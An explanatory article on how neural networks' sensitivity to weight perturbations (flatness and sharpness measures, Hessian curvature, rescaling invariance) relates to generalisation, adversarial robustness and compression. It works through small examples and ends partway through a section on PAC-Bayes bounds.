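# How a neural network's sensitivity to weight changes relates to generalisation, adversarial robustness and compression

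## What does it mean for a network to be sensitive to changes in its weights?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. An input such as an image or a passage of text enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer outputs a score for each possible answer, such as each class of object for an image classifier or each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) for a language model.

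Training sets the network's weights. A loss function compares the network's output with the correct answer and returns a number that is larger when the output is worse. The training algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss over a set of examples called the training data. Developers hold back a separate set, the test data, to measure how well the network does on examples that had no influence on its weights.

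A *weight perturbation* is a change added to the weights after training. *Sensitivity* is how much the network's output or loss changes under a weight perturbation of a given size. A network is *flat* if its loss rises little and *sharp* if its loss rises a lot. These terms come from picturing the loss as a landscape, with one horizontal direction for each weight and the loss as the height. Training ends near the floor of a valley, which is broad if the network is flat and narrow if it is sharp.

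### Three outcomes

The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on its training data. A classifier that gets 1% of its training images wrong and 6% of its test images wrong has a gap of about five percentage points. A network that does equally badly on both sets has no gap, so a small gap doesn't imply good performance.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the network misclassify it. Such changes can greatly reduce accuracy, even in networks trained to resist them. On RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers under attack, the top-listed model for CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs in ten classes) correctly classifies 93.68% of ordinary test images and 73.71% of attacked ones. For a single image, the *margin* is the score the network gives the right class minus the highest score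 it gives any other. An attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero.

The remaining outcome is compression, which takes two main forms. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values, such as sixteen values for four bits. Post-training quantisation does this without retraining the network. *Pruning* sets some weights to zero, either one at a time or, as *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) describes, by removing or narrowing whole layers. Both are judged by how much accuracy the network keeps.

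Researchers have for some time linked weight sensitivity to generalisation, adversarial robustness and compression. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues justified studying it by pointing to compression, the generalisation gap, and attacks that alter the weights directly by flipping bits in a computer's memory. These attacks differ from adversarial examples, which alter the input and leave the weights unchanged.

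### Three kinds of weight perturbation

Random noise is the simplest kind of weight change. It occurs in practice on analog chips, which store weights as physical quantities and so can't hold them exactly. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) studies how to train networks that withstand such noise and tests the methods on simulated analog hardware.

A worst-case perturbation is the most harmful weight change within a set limit, and papers define that limit differently. Tsai and colleagues let every weight in a layer move by at most a fixed amount, while *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) limits the change to each layer in proportion to the size of that layer's weights. Papers also differ in which loss they measure. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) uses both random and worst-case perturbations and measures the *robust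 loss*, meaning the loss on adversarial examples. According to that paper, a network whose ordinary loss is flat is not necessarily robust.

Random and worst-case perturbations of the same length can have very different effects. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three language models, each with seven or eight billion weights, along random directions and along the worst direction their optimiser could find. Along random directions, the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Along the worst direction, the scores had already collapsed at the smallest step tested. For one model and one safety test, the team found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the score unchanged at a given noise level. But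 these tests mark each answer right or wrong, so they miss small changes. When the team instead scored the models by the probability they gave to the correct text, the loss rose smoothly, with no flat region.

Rounding and deleting weights are a separate kind of perturbation. Once the developer has picked a method, the weights determine the perturbation, which is why Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, calls it deterministic. Rounding a weight of 0.34 to the nearest tenth adds −0.04, and deleting it adds −0.34. Nobody chooses these changes to do harm, but they aren't guaranteed to behave like random noise either.

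A larger change to a network's weights can reduce its accuracy less than a smaller one. In *Up or Down?*, Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020) rounded only the first layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, to four bits and measured accuracy on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Rounding every weight to its nearest value, which makes the smallest possible change to each, gave 52.29%. Rounding all of them up, or all of them down, gave 0.10%, no better than guessing. Of 100 random roundings, in which each weight went up or down by chance, 48 gave higher accuracy than rounding to nearest, and the best reached 63.06%.

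The effects of deleting weights are just as uneven. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a single weight of the language model Mistral-7B to zero, and its accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In five other models they deleted two of the largest weights, and accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. They had located the Mistral weight from earlier work that traced abnormally large signals inside the network, but picked the others by size alone, so those five models may well contain a critical weight that they missed. Still, the size of a weight is clearly a poor guide to the damage caused by deleting it. They also cite work in which researchers removed 30–50% of a model's weights without retraining.

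### The second-order expansion

A standard approximation from calculus puts all of these perturbations on one footing. Write w for the list of all the weights, u for the perturbation and L for the loss. For small u,

L(w + u) − L(w) ≈ g·u + ½ uᵀHu

Here g is the *gradient*, a list of slopes that give how fast the loss rises as each weight alone increases. The product g·u multiplies each slope by the change in its weight and adds up the results. H is the *Hessian*, a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Its diagonal entries measure how each weight's slope changes as that weight moves, which is the weight's own curvature. The other entries measure how one weight's slope changes as a different weight moves, which is the interaction between the pair. Doubling the perturbation doubles the gradient term and quadruples the curvature term.

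At a minimum of the average loss, the gradient is zero, because otherwise a small step downhill would lower the loss further. Training stops near a minimum, so the gradient term is nearly zero and the curvature term accounts for most of the change in loss. Recent methods for compressing language models still start from this expansion. *Align, Then Correct* (2026) takes the average gradient to be about zero and approximates the Hessian, which is too large to compute because it would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights.

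*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning, lists three conditions for the approximation to hold when weights are deleted: training has brought the gradient close to zero, the perturbation is small, and the Hessian stays constant between the old weights and the new ones. The last two are less likely to hold when a deleted weight is large.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows all this has one input, one hidden unit and two weights. Its output is w₂·relu(w₁·x). Suppose there is one training example, with x = 1 and a target of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. When w₁ ≥ 0, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero at w₁ = w₂ = 1. The gradient there is also zero, and all four entries of the Hessian equal 1, so the second-order expansion gives a rise in loss of ½(u₁ + u₂)² when the weights change by u₁ and u₂.

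| Change to (w₁, w₂) | Actual rise in loss | Rise according to the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| (+0.1, +0.1) | 0.02205 | 0.02 |
| (+0.1, −0.1) | 0.00005 | 0 |
| (0, −1), deleting w₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −1), deleting both | 0.5 | 2 |

The changes in the top two rows have the same length, but raising both weights increases the loss about 440 times as much as raising one and lowering the other. This is because the output depends only on the product w₁w₂, where opposite changes nearly cancel. Sensitivity therefore depends on the direction of a perturbation as well as its size. The expansion gives an average rise of 0.01 over all directions at that length, half the worst case. In a network with a million weights and a single curved direction, the average would be a millionth of the worst case.

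The approximation fails in the bottom row. Deleting both weights raises the loss no more than deleting one, since the output is zero either way, but the expansion gives four times the actual rise because it uses the curvature at (1, 1) all the way to (0, 0). The example also shows why sensitivity is hard to measure, since weights of 2 and 0.5 compute the same function as weights of 1 and 1 but have different curvature.

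### What the average conceals

At a minimum, the gradient averaged over all examples is zero, but the gradients for individual examples need not be. For instance, the two-weight network could have two training examples instead of one, both with x = 1 but with targets of 0.8 and 1.2. The average loss is still lowest when w₁w₂ = 1, which puts the output halfway between the targets. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the slope for each weight is +0.2 on the example with the lower target and −0.2 on the other, so the slopes cancel. Raising both weights by 0.1 increases the average loss by 0.022, as before, but the loss on the first example rises by 0.064 while the loss on the second falls by 0.020.

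Xu describes the same cancellation in language models, where the average gradient is near zero but the loss on single tokens can still shift a good deal. The exception is interpolation, where one setting of the weights minimises the loss on every example at once (*Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, 2023). The gradient on each example is then zero as well. An image classifier with enough weights can come close to this, but a language model cannot because the same opening words continue differently in different documents.

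The effect is visible in compressed models. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of the language model Qwen3-32B to four bits. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points and its loss on a collection of web text rose by 0.7%, but its top-ranked next token changed at 10.7% of positions. At many of those positions, the margin between the leading tokens was presumably already small. The same experiment shows that tolerance of rounding comes from training. In an untrained copy of the network, with random weights and almost the same relative rounding error, the error in the final internal signals was 5.5 times as large. In the trained network, the error each layer introduces partly cancels the error from earlier layers.

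Researchers disagree about whether the average gradient is small enough to ignore. *VisionMX* (2026) points out that pretraining alone does not bring it to zero. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) finds that it becomes significant partway through quantising a language model, because errors accumulate and move the weights away from the minimum. *C-PTQ* (2026) finds that keeping it has negligible benefit. These last two results come from different quantisation methods, so both may be right.

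*Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) helps show how large each term is, at least for one model. They rounded the weights of the language model Llama 3.2 1B to four bits, then measured the loss after moving the original weights all or part of the way to the rounded values. The full change raised the loss by 0.100, and the gradient term accounts for less than a hundredth of that rise. A tenth of the change raised the loss by 0.001. At a thousandth of the change, the gradient term accounts for nearly all of the rise.

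When Hu and colleagues rounded weights to four bits, the expansion seems to have held well enough along the line from the original weights to the rounded ones, but the shortcut they used to estimate the Hessian failed. They conclude instead that the rounding takes the weights outside the region where the expansion holds, because their estimate of its two terms fell far short of the actual rise in loss. In their loss figures, however, a tenth of the weight change produced a hundredth of the rise, as expected from a curvature term. After subtracting the gradient term, the remaining rise is close to 0.09 or 0.10 times the square of the fraction of the change applied, for fractions from 1/200 to 1. Their estimate of the curvature term was −0.00006, which has the wrong sign and is more than a thousand times too small. Coarser rounding could still break the expansion, as *VisionMX* cautions, and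 so could perturbations that push many ReLU-like units across their kinks.

### Three hypotheses

Sensitivity to weight changes may be related to generalisation, adversarial robustness and compression. There is a simple intuition for each link, but each is a hypothesis to test.

Test data are a different sample from the same source as the training data, so the test loss, as a function of the weights, should look like a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A slight shift raises the loss only a little at the bottom of a broad valley but a lot in a narrow one, so flatter networks should have smaller generalisation gaps. PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees about randomly perturbed copies of a network, are an attempt to make this argument rigorous.

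Sensitivity to weight changes may be related to adversarial robustness because changing the first layer's weights can have the same effect on the output as changing the input, as Chen and colleagues note in their study of random and worst directions. A network that tolerates one kind of change might therefore tolerate the other. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) questions this because flatness concerns the average loss, which can barely change even when the loss on one example changes a lot, and an attacker needs only that one example.

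Flatness helps compression almost by definition. Rounding and deleting weights are both weight perturbations, so they should harm a flatter network less. Methods that use curvature to choose which weights to delete already rely on this. It is still an open question whether flatness along random or worst-case directions predicts the damage from a particular rounding or pruning method, which moves the weights in one specific direction.

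## How is sensitivity to weight changes measured?

Researchers mostly use five measures of sensitivity, each of which summarises how the loss behaves near the trained weights as a single number. The largest Hessian eigenvalue and the Hessian trace measure the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. To compute average-case sharpness, worst-case sharpness and the largest tolerated noise level, they perturb the weights and record the loss.

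### Curvature at the trained weights

When the weights move a distance r along a direction v of length 1, the second-order term in the expansion of the loss is ½r²·vᵀHv, where H is the Hessian and vᵀHv is the curvature along v. The *largest eigenvalue* of the Hessian, λmax, is the highest curvature in any direction. The *trace*, tr(H), is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Dividing the trace by the number of weights gives the average curvature over all directions.

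The largest eigenvalue and the trace each leave out most of the information in the Hessian, so they can rank the same networks differently. Suppose network A has a million weights, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in all the others, while network B, of the same size, has a curvature of 0.001 in every direction. The largest eigenvalue is 100 for A and 0.001 for B, but the trace is 100 for A and 1,000 for B. A is therefore sharper by the largest eigenvalue but flatter by the trace. Both measures describe the loss only very close to the current weights, so they miss a loss that is flat there but climbs steeply further away.

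Neither measure requires computing the full Hessian. A program can estimate the product Hv for a given vector v from the difference between the gradient at the trained weights and the gradient a tiny step away along v, which takes about two gradient evaluations. To find the largest eigenvalue, it repeatedly multiplies a random vector by H, rescaling it each time. The vector turns towards the steepest direction, and the factor by which each multiplication lengthens it approaches λmax. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), where every Hessian entry is 1, H turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). It then turns (1, 1) into (2, 2), doubling its length, so the largest eigenvalue is 2.

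Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of the Hessian H by drawing random vectors v with entries of +1 or −1 and averaging vᵀHv. The interaction terms between weights cancel on average, which leaves the sum of the diagonal entries. In the same network, vᵀHv is 4 for (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1), and their average is the trace, 2. The estimate is noisy when the network is large and only a few vectors are drawn.

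### Perturbing the weights

*Average-case sharpness* is the expected rise in loss under random noise, E[L(w + u)] − L(w), where each entry of u is usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For small σ it is about ½σ²·tr(H), where H is the Hessian of the loss. Estimating it takes one pass through the data for each noise sample and no gradients, and the measure is still meaningful when the noise is too large for this approximation to hold. However, it largely misses rare directions in which the loss rises sharply.

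*Worst-case sharpness* is the largest rise in loss within a set distance ρ of the weights w, max L(w + u) − L(w) over all u no longer than ρ. For small ρ it is about ½ρ²·λmax. No practical search is certain to find the true maximum, so a computed value is a lower bound. A common shortcut is to take a single step of length ρ along the gradient g, u = ρ·g/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *ASAM*). This shortcut comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the loss at the most harmful nearby weights.

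That shortcut fails at an exact minimum, where the gradient is zero and has no direction. Researchers avoid this by using small batches of data, whose gradients are not zero. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a benchmark of such measures, takes one step per batch and averages the results. The result then depends on the batch size. For the two-weight network with targets of 0.8 and 1.2 and ρ = 0.1, the worst perturbation for the average loss raises that loss by 0.011. If each example is its own batch, with its own worst step, the average rise is 0.038.

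The *largest tolerated noise level* is the most random noise that can be added to a network's weights before its performance becomes worse than a chosen limit. *QGen* (2024), a study of quantised networks, uses the largest noise level, σ, that keeps the expected training loss at or below 0.1. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures. These included the inverse square of this noise level, which is larger for sharper networks, and a counterpart based on the worst-case weight change instead of random noise. Finding σ requires a search over noise levels, with several noise samples tested at each. The result is easy to interpret, but changing the limit can change which of two networks appears more sensitive.

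### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that such measures of sensitivity can change while the network's function stays the same. For any positive α, relu(αz) = α·relu(z), so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's weights by α leaves every output unchanged, along with the generalisation gap and all the margins. But the Hessian's entries for the first of these layers are divided by α², those for the next layer are multiplied by α², and those that pair the two layers stay the same.

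In the two-weight network, the weights (10, 0.1) give the same function as (1, 1), but the diagonal entries of the Hessian change from 1 and 1 to 0.01 and 100. Every plain measure of sensitivity changes as well.

| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Average-case sharpness, σ = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Worst-case sharpness, ρ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.500 |
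| Largest σ with expected loss at most 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.045 |

At (10, 0.1), a perturbation of length 0.1 can set w₂ to zero. Dinh and colleagues apply the same idea to larger networks by shrinking one layer until a perturbation of the permitted length can set all its weights to zero, which makes the network's output constant. They also show that rescaling a deep network can make many Hessian eigenvalues large at once, so ignoring the few largest does not help.

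An older definition measures flatness as the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero, so it cannot distinguish flat minima from sharp ones. In the two-weight network, the region is a strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The strip gets thinner as w₁ grows, but too slowly for its area to be finite.

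Rescaling the weights has the same effect in a full-sized network. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* reports a largest eigenvalue of 1990 for an adversarially trained image classifier. Doubling the weights reduced it to 505, and halving them raised it to 7936, with no change in robustness. Both changes are close to the factor of four expected from the algebra.

The first of two replies to the objection concerns which networks training produces. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, point out that rescaling changes the loss when it includes weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so training with weight decay would favour the balanced version.

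The other reply is that rescaling sometimes matters. On an analog chip that adds noise of a fixed size to every weight, the network with weights (10, 0.1) is more fragile, so the plain measures should change under rescaling. But generalisation and adversarial robustness depend only on the function the network computes, so a measure that rescaling can set to almost any value cannot explain them by itself.

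### Sizing perturbations relative to the weights

One remedy is to let large weights move further than small ones. The *adaptive sharpness* of Kwon and colleagues is the largest rise in loss over all changes u_i = |w_i|·δ_i for which δ has length at most ρ. In the two-weight network, the perturbed loss becomes ½((1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) − 1)², which does not depend on the weights, so for ρ = 0.1 the adaptive sharpness is 0.011 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). It takes as much computation as worst-case sharpness.

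In practice, researchers add a constant to |w_i| so that small weights can move too, which brings back some dependence on scale. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes its worst-case perturbations proportional to |w_i| + 1 and its random ones proportional to 10|w_i| + 1. With the first rule, the measured curvature is 8 at (1, 1) and 122 at (10, 0.1), and with the second it is 242 and 502. Adding only 0.01 to |w_i| gives 2.04 and 2.21. Since most weights in a large network are far below 1, an added constant of 1 can easily dominate the sum, leaving something close to the plain measure. This is presumably why *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) calls the training method built on adaptive sharpness only partly scale-invariant.

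*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* instead limits the change to each layer in proportion to the norm of that layer's full weight vector. If each of the two weights can move by up to 10% of its size, the worst rise is 0.022 at both settings. This limit corrects for the rescaling of whole layers, but not for the rescaling of a single hidden unit, which multiplies the weights into the unit by α and divides the weights out of it by α.

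A network with two hidden units shows how scaling perturbations by layer differs from scaling them by weight. All four weights are 1, the input is 1 and the target is 2. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but changes the lengths of the two layers from 1.41 and 1.41 to 10.05 and 1.005. If each layer can move by 1% of its length, the worst rise in loss goes from about 0.0008 to about 0.020, because the first layer can now move further and most of that movement can go to the second unit, whose weights are still 1. Adaptive sharpness with a separate scale for each weight is the same before and after the change.

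Even adaptive sharpness does not remove every symmetry. Kwon and colleagues leave biases (constants added to a unit's input) unscaled because shifting them can also leave the function unchanged. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, whose output stays the same when all the scores shift equally. Adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore changes the weights' sizes but not the predictions. In the attention layers of language models, some weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them also changes the weights' sizes without changing the predictions.

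### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, multiply curvature by the size of the weights. For one chosen layer, let w_s be the weights into unit s, and let H_{s,s'} be the block of the Hessian that pairs the weights of unit s with those of unit s'. *Relative flatness* is then

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s'⟩ · tr(H_{s,s'}),

where the sum runs over all pairs of units and ⟨w_s, w_s'⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Despite the name, a higher κ means a sharper network. For the second layer of the two-weight network, κ is w₂² times that weight's own curvature, which is 1 × 1 at (1, 1) and 0.01 × 100 at (10, 0.1). Both equal 1, and the first layer gives the same result.

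Petzka and colleagues derive the formula by changing the layer's weights from w to w + δwA, where A is a random rotation or reflection and δ is small. Averaged over A, the loss at a minimum rises by about δ²κ/2m, where m is the number of inputs to the layer. So relative flatness is a form of average-case sharpness, restricted to one layer and with perturbations that scale with its weights.

Rescaling whole layers leaves κ unchanged, and so does rescaling a single unit, unless that unit feeds the chosen layer. In the network with two hidden units, rescaling one of them raises κ for the output layer from 4 to 102. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by standardising each incoming signal according to its variation over the data and adjusting the weights to match.

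Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) note in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that the measure takes a lot of computation because of its Hessian blocks. A classifier with ten classes has 100 of these blocks in its last layer. The measure also misses any sharpness in the layers it leaves out.

### Measures based on Fisher information

A third remedy measures a weight change by its effect on the network's predictions. The *Fisher information matrix*, F, describes how quickly the predicted probabilities change with the weights. To compute F, one draws an output from the network's own predictions, takes the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights, multiplies every pair of entries in that gradient, and averages the products over inputs and outputs. For the two-weight network with its squared-error loss, F equals the Hessian at the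 minimum.

The *Fisher–Rao norm* is wᵀFw or, in some papers, its square root. Computing it requires gradients but no Hessian. In the two-weight network wᵀFw is 4 at both settings, and rescaling layers or single units never changes it. However, wᵀFw measures only how the predictions respond to multiplying all the weights by a common factor, so a network could be very sensitive to weight changes in other directions without affecting it.

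Fisher information can also set the size of perturbations. One method in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* scales each weight's perturbation by 1/√(1 + ηf), where f is the squared gradient for that weight and η is a constant. When ηf is much larger than 1, rescaling a layer's weights changes their perturbations by the same factor, but when ηf is much smaller than 1, the perturbations stay about the same size.

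### Newer proposals

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, measure how unevenly curvature is spread across directions. They divide each eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian by the trace, which gives fractions p_i that add up to 1, and compute

Rényi sharpness = −(1/(1 − a)) · log Σ p_iᵃ.

The order a is a positive number other than 1, and smaller values give more weight to the small eigenvalues. The measure is −0.69 when the curvature is split equally between two directions and reaches its maximum, 0, when all the curvature is in one direction. To avoid forming the Hessian H, Zhang and colleagues use Hutchinson's method for the trace and the Lanczos method for the powers of the eigenvalues. The Lanczos method repeatedly computes products Hv, where v is a vector, to build a small matrix that approximates the Hessian.

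Rényi sharpness captures the shape of the whole spectrum, which the trace and the largest eigenvalue miss, but ignores its overall size. A layer with 100 times the curvature in every direction gets the same score, which is also why rescaling a whole layer has no effect. Rescaling single units does change the score. If two incoming signals give equal curvature and one becomes ten times as strong, the score for order a = 0.5 rises from −0.69 to −0.18. Zhang and colleagues recommend an order of 0.5 or 1.5 depending on the shape of the spectrum, and in 1,451 of 1,630 cases the order that best tracked the generalisation gap agreed with their rule. The correlations they report use the best order for each case, which makes the measure look somewhat better, although they also tuned the perturbation size for two of its rivals.

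Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, propose tr(F⁻¹H), the curvature of the loss relative to the curvature of the predictions. At a minimum of the loss, this quantity is unchanged by any smooth change of coordinates that preserves the function, of which rescaling is only one example. But the proof requires F to be invertible, which it isn't in a ReLU network. Moving the weights along a rescaling direction doesn't change the predictions, so F is zero in that direction. In the two-weight network, restricting the measure to the one direction that does change the predictions gives 1 at both settings.

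In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonals of F and H and add a small constant to each entry of F to avoid dividing by zero. They acknowledge that this version is only approximately invariant. In the two-weight network, with a constant of 0.01, the measure is 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1).

The paper's results also suggest that the measure adds little to the Hessian trace in some settings. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the Fisher-based figure is close to 500 times the Hessian trace for every batch size and training algorithm, so the two rank the networks identically. This would happen if the added constant outweighed most entries of F. The paper also gives a generalisation bound, but as printed, the bound falls as sharpness rises, which contradicts the accompanying text.

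Dividing by F has a deeper problem. Shoham and colleagues prove that F and H are equal for a calibrated network (one whose predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies) if its errors are also uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. tr(F⁻¹H) is then just the number of weights, so it is the same for every network of a given size. They propose the *soft rank*, tr(H(H + λI)⁻¹), where λ is the strength of the weight decay and I is the identity matrix. It roughly counts the directions whose curvature exceeds λ. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.995 at (1, 1) and 0.9999 at (10, 0.1), so rescaling barely changes it. However, it cannot distinguish steep directions from extremely steep ones.

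| Measure | Unchanged by rescaling a layer? | Unchanged by rescaling one unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, largest eigenvalue, fixed-size perturbations | No | No |
| Perturbations sized per layer | Yes | No |
| Perturbations sized per weight, no added constant | Yes | Yes |
| Relative flatness | Yes | Yes, except for units feeding the chosen layer |
| Fisher–Rao norm | Yes | Yes |
| Rényi sharpness of a layer | Yes | No |
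| tr(F⁻¹H) | Yes, within directions that alter the predictions | Yes, within directions that alter the predictions |
| Soft rank | Approximately, for small λ | Approximately, for small λ |

### Conflicting rankings

Even without rescaling, two measures can rank the flatness of two minima differently. Mason-Williams and colleagues give the example of Himmelblau's function, a standard two-variable test problem with four minima, all with value zero. At the minimum (3, 2), the Hessian trace is 108.0 and the largest eigenvalue is 82.3. At another, near (−2.81, 3.13), they are 145.4 and 80.6. The minimum at (3, 2) is therefore flatter by trace but sharper by largest eigenvalue.

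Trained networks can show the same reversal. Ahmed and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with two algorithms, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. The Hessian trace was 826 with SGD and 1,158 with Adam, but the Fisher-based measure was about 386,000 with SGD and 227,000 with Adam. Adam's network was therefore sharper by the trace but flatter by the Fisher-based measure. Test accuracy was 80.3% with SGD and 79.4% with Adam, so the network that generalised better was the flatter one only when flatness was measured by the trace.

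Papers sometimes use the same name for different measures. Mason-Williams and colleagues use "SAM-sharpness" for an average over 100 perturbed copies of the network, while SAM itself uses one step in approximately the direction that increases the loss most. Shoham and colleagues argue that flatness is meaningless without a specified way to measure distance between settings of the weights. Anyone claiming that one network is flatter than another should therefore name the measure and, if it involves perturbing the weights, give the size and scaling of the perturbations.

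## Why should a network that tolerates weight changes generalise?

Low training error alone doesn't guarantee good predictions on new data, because a large network can learn randomly assigned labels. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network with 472,000 weights on 55,000 images of digits with random labels. It misclassified 0.7% of the training images and 50.8% of the test images. A network of the same design trained on the correct labels misclassified 1.8% of the test images. Something other than training error must explain this difference, and tolerance of weight changes is one candidate. Theorists have tried to derive guarantees of generalisation from that tolerance, using description length, random noise and compression.

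### Fewer bits per weight

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, gave an argument based on description length, the number of bits it takes to write a network down. A weight that can move without changing the output much can be stored less precisely, which takes fewer bits. They draw a box around the trained weights within which the output changes by no more than a small fixed amount. If weight i can move by Δᵢ in either direction, the description takes −Σ log₂ Δᵢ bits, plus a constant.

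A sender can encode a weight by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Each halving uses one bit to record which half contains the weight. The sender stops once the remaining interval lies within the weight's tolerance. If the possible values run from −1 to 1, a tolerance of 0.1 takes four or five bits and a tolerance of 0.001 takes ten or eleven. Over a million weights, the difference is about 6.6 million bits.

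A short description helps because there are few short descriptions. With b bits, one can describe at most 2ᵇ networks. For a single network fixed before anyone sees the data, the chance that its error rate on n training examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most exp(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the 2ᵇ networks is at most 2ᵇ times as large. Setting that product equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all of these networks at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

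true error ≤ training error + √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.26 for a description of 10,000 bits and 2.6 for a million bits. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 holds for any network, and researchers call it *vacuous*. To bring the penalty below 1, the description must be shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example. For the digit network, that is a third of a bit per weight, so most of its weights would have to add no bits to the description. Even so, *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) found in experiments that deep networks can compress their training data, after including the bits needed to encode the weights.

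Hochreiter and Schmidhuber add that wide tolerances are not enough. Among boxes of equal volume, which need the same number of bits, they look for the one in which moving any weight to the edge of its range changes the output by the same amount. This choice minimises the average change in output inside the box. They built a training method on this idea and compared it with ordinary training ten times, on a noisy two-class task with 200 training points. On average, ordinary training ended 1.22 percentage points above the lowest achievable error of 9.27%, and their method ended 0.08 points above it. The networks had only 20 hidden units, so the result is weak evidence about modern networks.

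### Random noise in place of a box

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the box with random noise. They involve two probability distributions over weights. The *prior*, P, must be fixed before anyone sees the training data. The other distribution, Q, describes randomly perturbed copies of the trained network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q is from P: it is zero when they are the same and grows as Q concentrates where P puts little probability. In a common form, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q at once:

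average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

The proof takes four steps. Write gap(v) for the difference between the training error and the true error of the network with weights v.

1. For any v fixed in advance, the average of exp(2n·gap(v)²) over possible training sets is at most 2√n. Since P doesn't depend on the data, this still holds after averaging over P.
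2. A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of exp(2n·gap²) under P is at most 2√n/δ.
3. For any function φ, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) under P. Taking φ = 2n·gap² shows that 2n times the average of gap² under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).
4. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound.

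Suppose P and Q are Gaussians with standard deviation σ in every direction. P is centred on weights w₀, often the random weights from which training started, and Q is centred on the trained weights w. Then KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²), so a larger σ gives a smaller penalty. But a larger σ also raises the training error of the perturbed copies, and the size of that rise is the average-case sharpness, measured here in error rate instead of loss. A network that tolerates weight changes can therefore use a large σ, which makes the penalty small, without much increase in training error.

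The following table gives the penalty for weights at a distance of 10 from w₀, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Noise σ | KL(Q‖P) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.22 |
| 0.03 | 55,556 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 2.2 |

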